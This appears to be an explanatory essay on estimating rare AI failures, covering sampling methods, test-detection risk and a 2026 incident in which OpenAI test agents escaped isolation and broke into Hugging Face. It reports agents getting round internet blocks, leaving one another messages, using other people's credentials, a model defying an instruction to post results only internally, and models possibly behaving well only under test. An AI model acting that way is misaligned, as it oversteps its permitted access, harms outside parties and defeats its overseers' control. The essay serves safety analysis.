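A less obvious danger is that the altered copy may misbehave differently from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the copy seldom gives some kind of bad answer that the original does give, the weights on those answers become enormous and the estimate can collapse. Most runs will then miss that kind of failure and look reassuring, for the same reason that most records in the mixture argument miss the enormous loss. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an altered copy. They use the model's internal activity to identify unfinished answers that look likely to end badly, and shift their effort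 towards those.

In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any examples of it. They asked how often random inputs would make each of three tiny models choose a particular next word. They picked words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input.

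Their main method of this kind splits the model's internal state, just before it chooses a word, into two parts. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual for one input in 10,000. Among about 65,000 inputs, each part will be unusual about 6.5 times, but probably never both at once. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and both parts are unusual in about 43 of them. The method therefore estimates a failure rate of one in 100 million, even though nobody has seen a failure.

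This calculation is right only if the parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton could ensure only that they were uncorrelated. Engineers made a similar assumption about separately written programs, and it proved false. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that outliers dominate the internal activity of language models, which makes this method overestimate the rarest probabilities.

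In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal state, and both were better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. According to the 2026 paper, it often finds none for the rarest events and estimates their probability as zero. Finding such inputs can be impossible in practice even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton's example is a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, though every output is about equally likely.

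They also needed a score that penalised errors in tiny probabilities, which the Brier score hardly does. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, their penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is about 6 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and about 992 for one 1,000 times too low. This asymmetry suits safety work, where an underestimate is usually the worse mistake.

Wu and Hilton's setting was far from a real chatbot, because the inputs were strings of unrelated words and the failure was a single word. The work still shows that developers can get evidence about a black-box model by measuring its internal state, even if they don't understand that state. They then need an assumption, such as independence, to turn the measurements into a probability.

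### Why the test record may not be a fair sample

Jones and colleagues took their test queries and later queries from the same source. But real users choose their own queries, and some try to make the model fail. Even rewording a query without meaning to cause a failure can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

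In one study, estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests predicted the worst results among the other 70%. But the split was random, so both groups came from the same source, and versions of one request could appear in both. Users also copy one another. If someone posts a query that gets a dangerous answer half the time, thousands of others may send it, and no earlier sample could have shown how popular it would become.

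Tasks are growing longer too. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. The chance of at least one harmful action is 0.1% over 10 steps and 63% over 10,000. The risk per step may also rise when the agent meets an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to upload them to GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked it. Earlier models had given up, so their clean record came partly from a lack of persistence and was a poor guide to a more persistent successor. As with a new version of a driverless car's software, each new model therefore raises the question of whether the old record still applies, and the new model is often more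 capable as well.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen designed software for its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, so the results did not show what the cars emitted on the road. Wu and Hilton raise the possibility that a language model could unintentionally be trained to do something similar, behaving well only when it detects signs of a test. More tests of the same kind would then lengthen the record without adding evidence about real use. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet after release, but their own methods are far from able to do this.

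### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two months of warnings. On 8 May an agent in training tried and failed to get around a block on internet access, without which its task was impossible. Later that month agents began leaving one another messages on an internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of the messages and internet access around then. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the later break-in.

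On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline and blocked the routes they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for solutions to their test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

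As with the fire model, whether the earlier record included failures like this one depends on how the failure is described. Agents had gotten around restrictions to finish a task several times since May, but OpenAI knows of no earlier case anywhere of agents attacking another company's systems together.

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These conditions were not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the messages and join in. Training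 had also sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and they did so more as training went on.

### Overtrust, or how a record becomes informative?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. On this reading, OpenAI relied too much on a record in which earlier escapes had done little damage. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

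Near misses are much more common than disasters, so developers can learn from them while the harm is still small, as seismologists learn from small earthquakes. OpenAI's post about long-running models makes this case. After models such as the one that uploaded its results misbehaved in limited internal use, the company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release models gradually and be ready to stop.

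The post appeared on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. It reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since access had resumed. That may well have been accurate, because the statement covered internal use with the new safeguards, and the break-in happened in tests without the usual ones. The good record in internal use was therefore no evidence about the tests.

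The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, on his Substack thezvi, that a developer who patches one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb." Developers patch the failures they notice, so the remaining failures are increasingly hidden ones, just as investors who look for steady returns tend to pick funds with hidden risks. The objection is strongest when each patch addresses only the latest incident. In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used, and the agents found another within days. A change that made agents less inclined to look for such routes would also protect against failures not yet seen.

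The events of May to July favour the first reading as an account of what OpenAI did, and the second as an account of what it could have done. By the end of May, the company's record contained informative incidents, including escapes, messages between agents and the use of other people's credentials. But near misses can improve a record only if the people who decide whether to continue hear about them. According to the company's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know how significant the messages were.

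### What OpenAI asked for before training again

After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment." OpenAI would look for that evidence in smaller training runs, evaluations of the models' behaviour and checks on its safeguards.

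OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from a monitor is a false alarm. In June, the staff had needed a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to continue it. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the monitor's developers already knew about the incident, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of failure would be.

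The company's demands resemble parts of a safety case, like the one Waymo makes before it releases new software. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. A safety case for training is harder to make, because the model that training will produce doesn't exist yet, so it has no track record. Smaller runs provide some evidence, but agents in OpenAI's training probed their surroundings more as a run went on, so a short run could look safer than a long one.

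Developers therefore need to limit what a model could do if it misbehaves, just as an insurer caps its losses in case its model is wrong. OpenAI plans several independent barriers between its agents and the internet. But an agent skilled enough to get past the first barrier is more likely than other agents to get past the second, so testing each barrier separately would overstate their combined safety.
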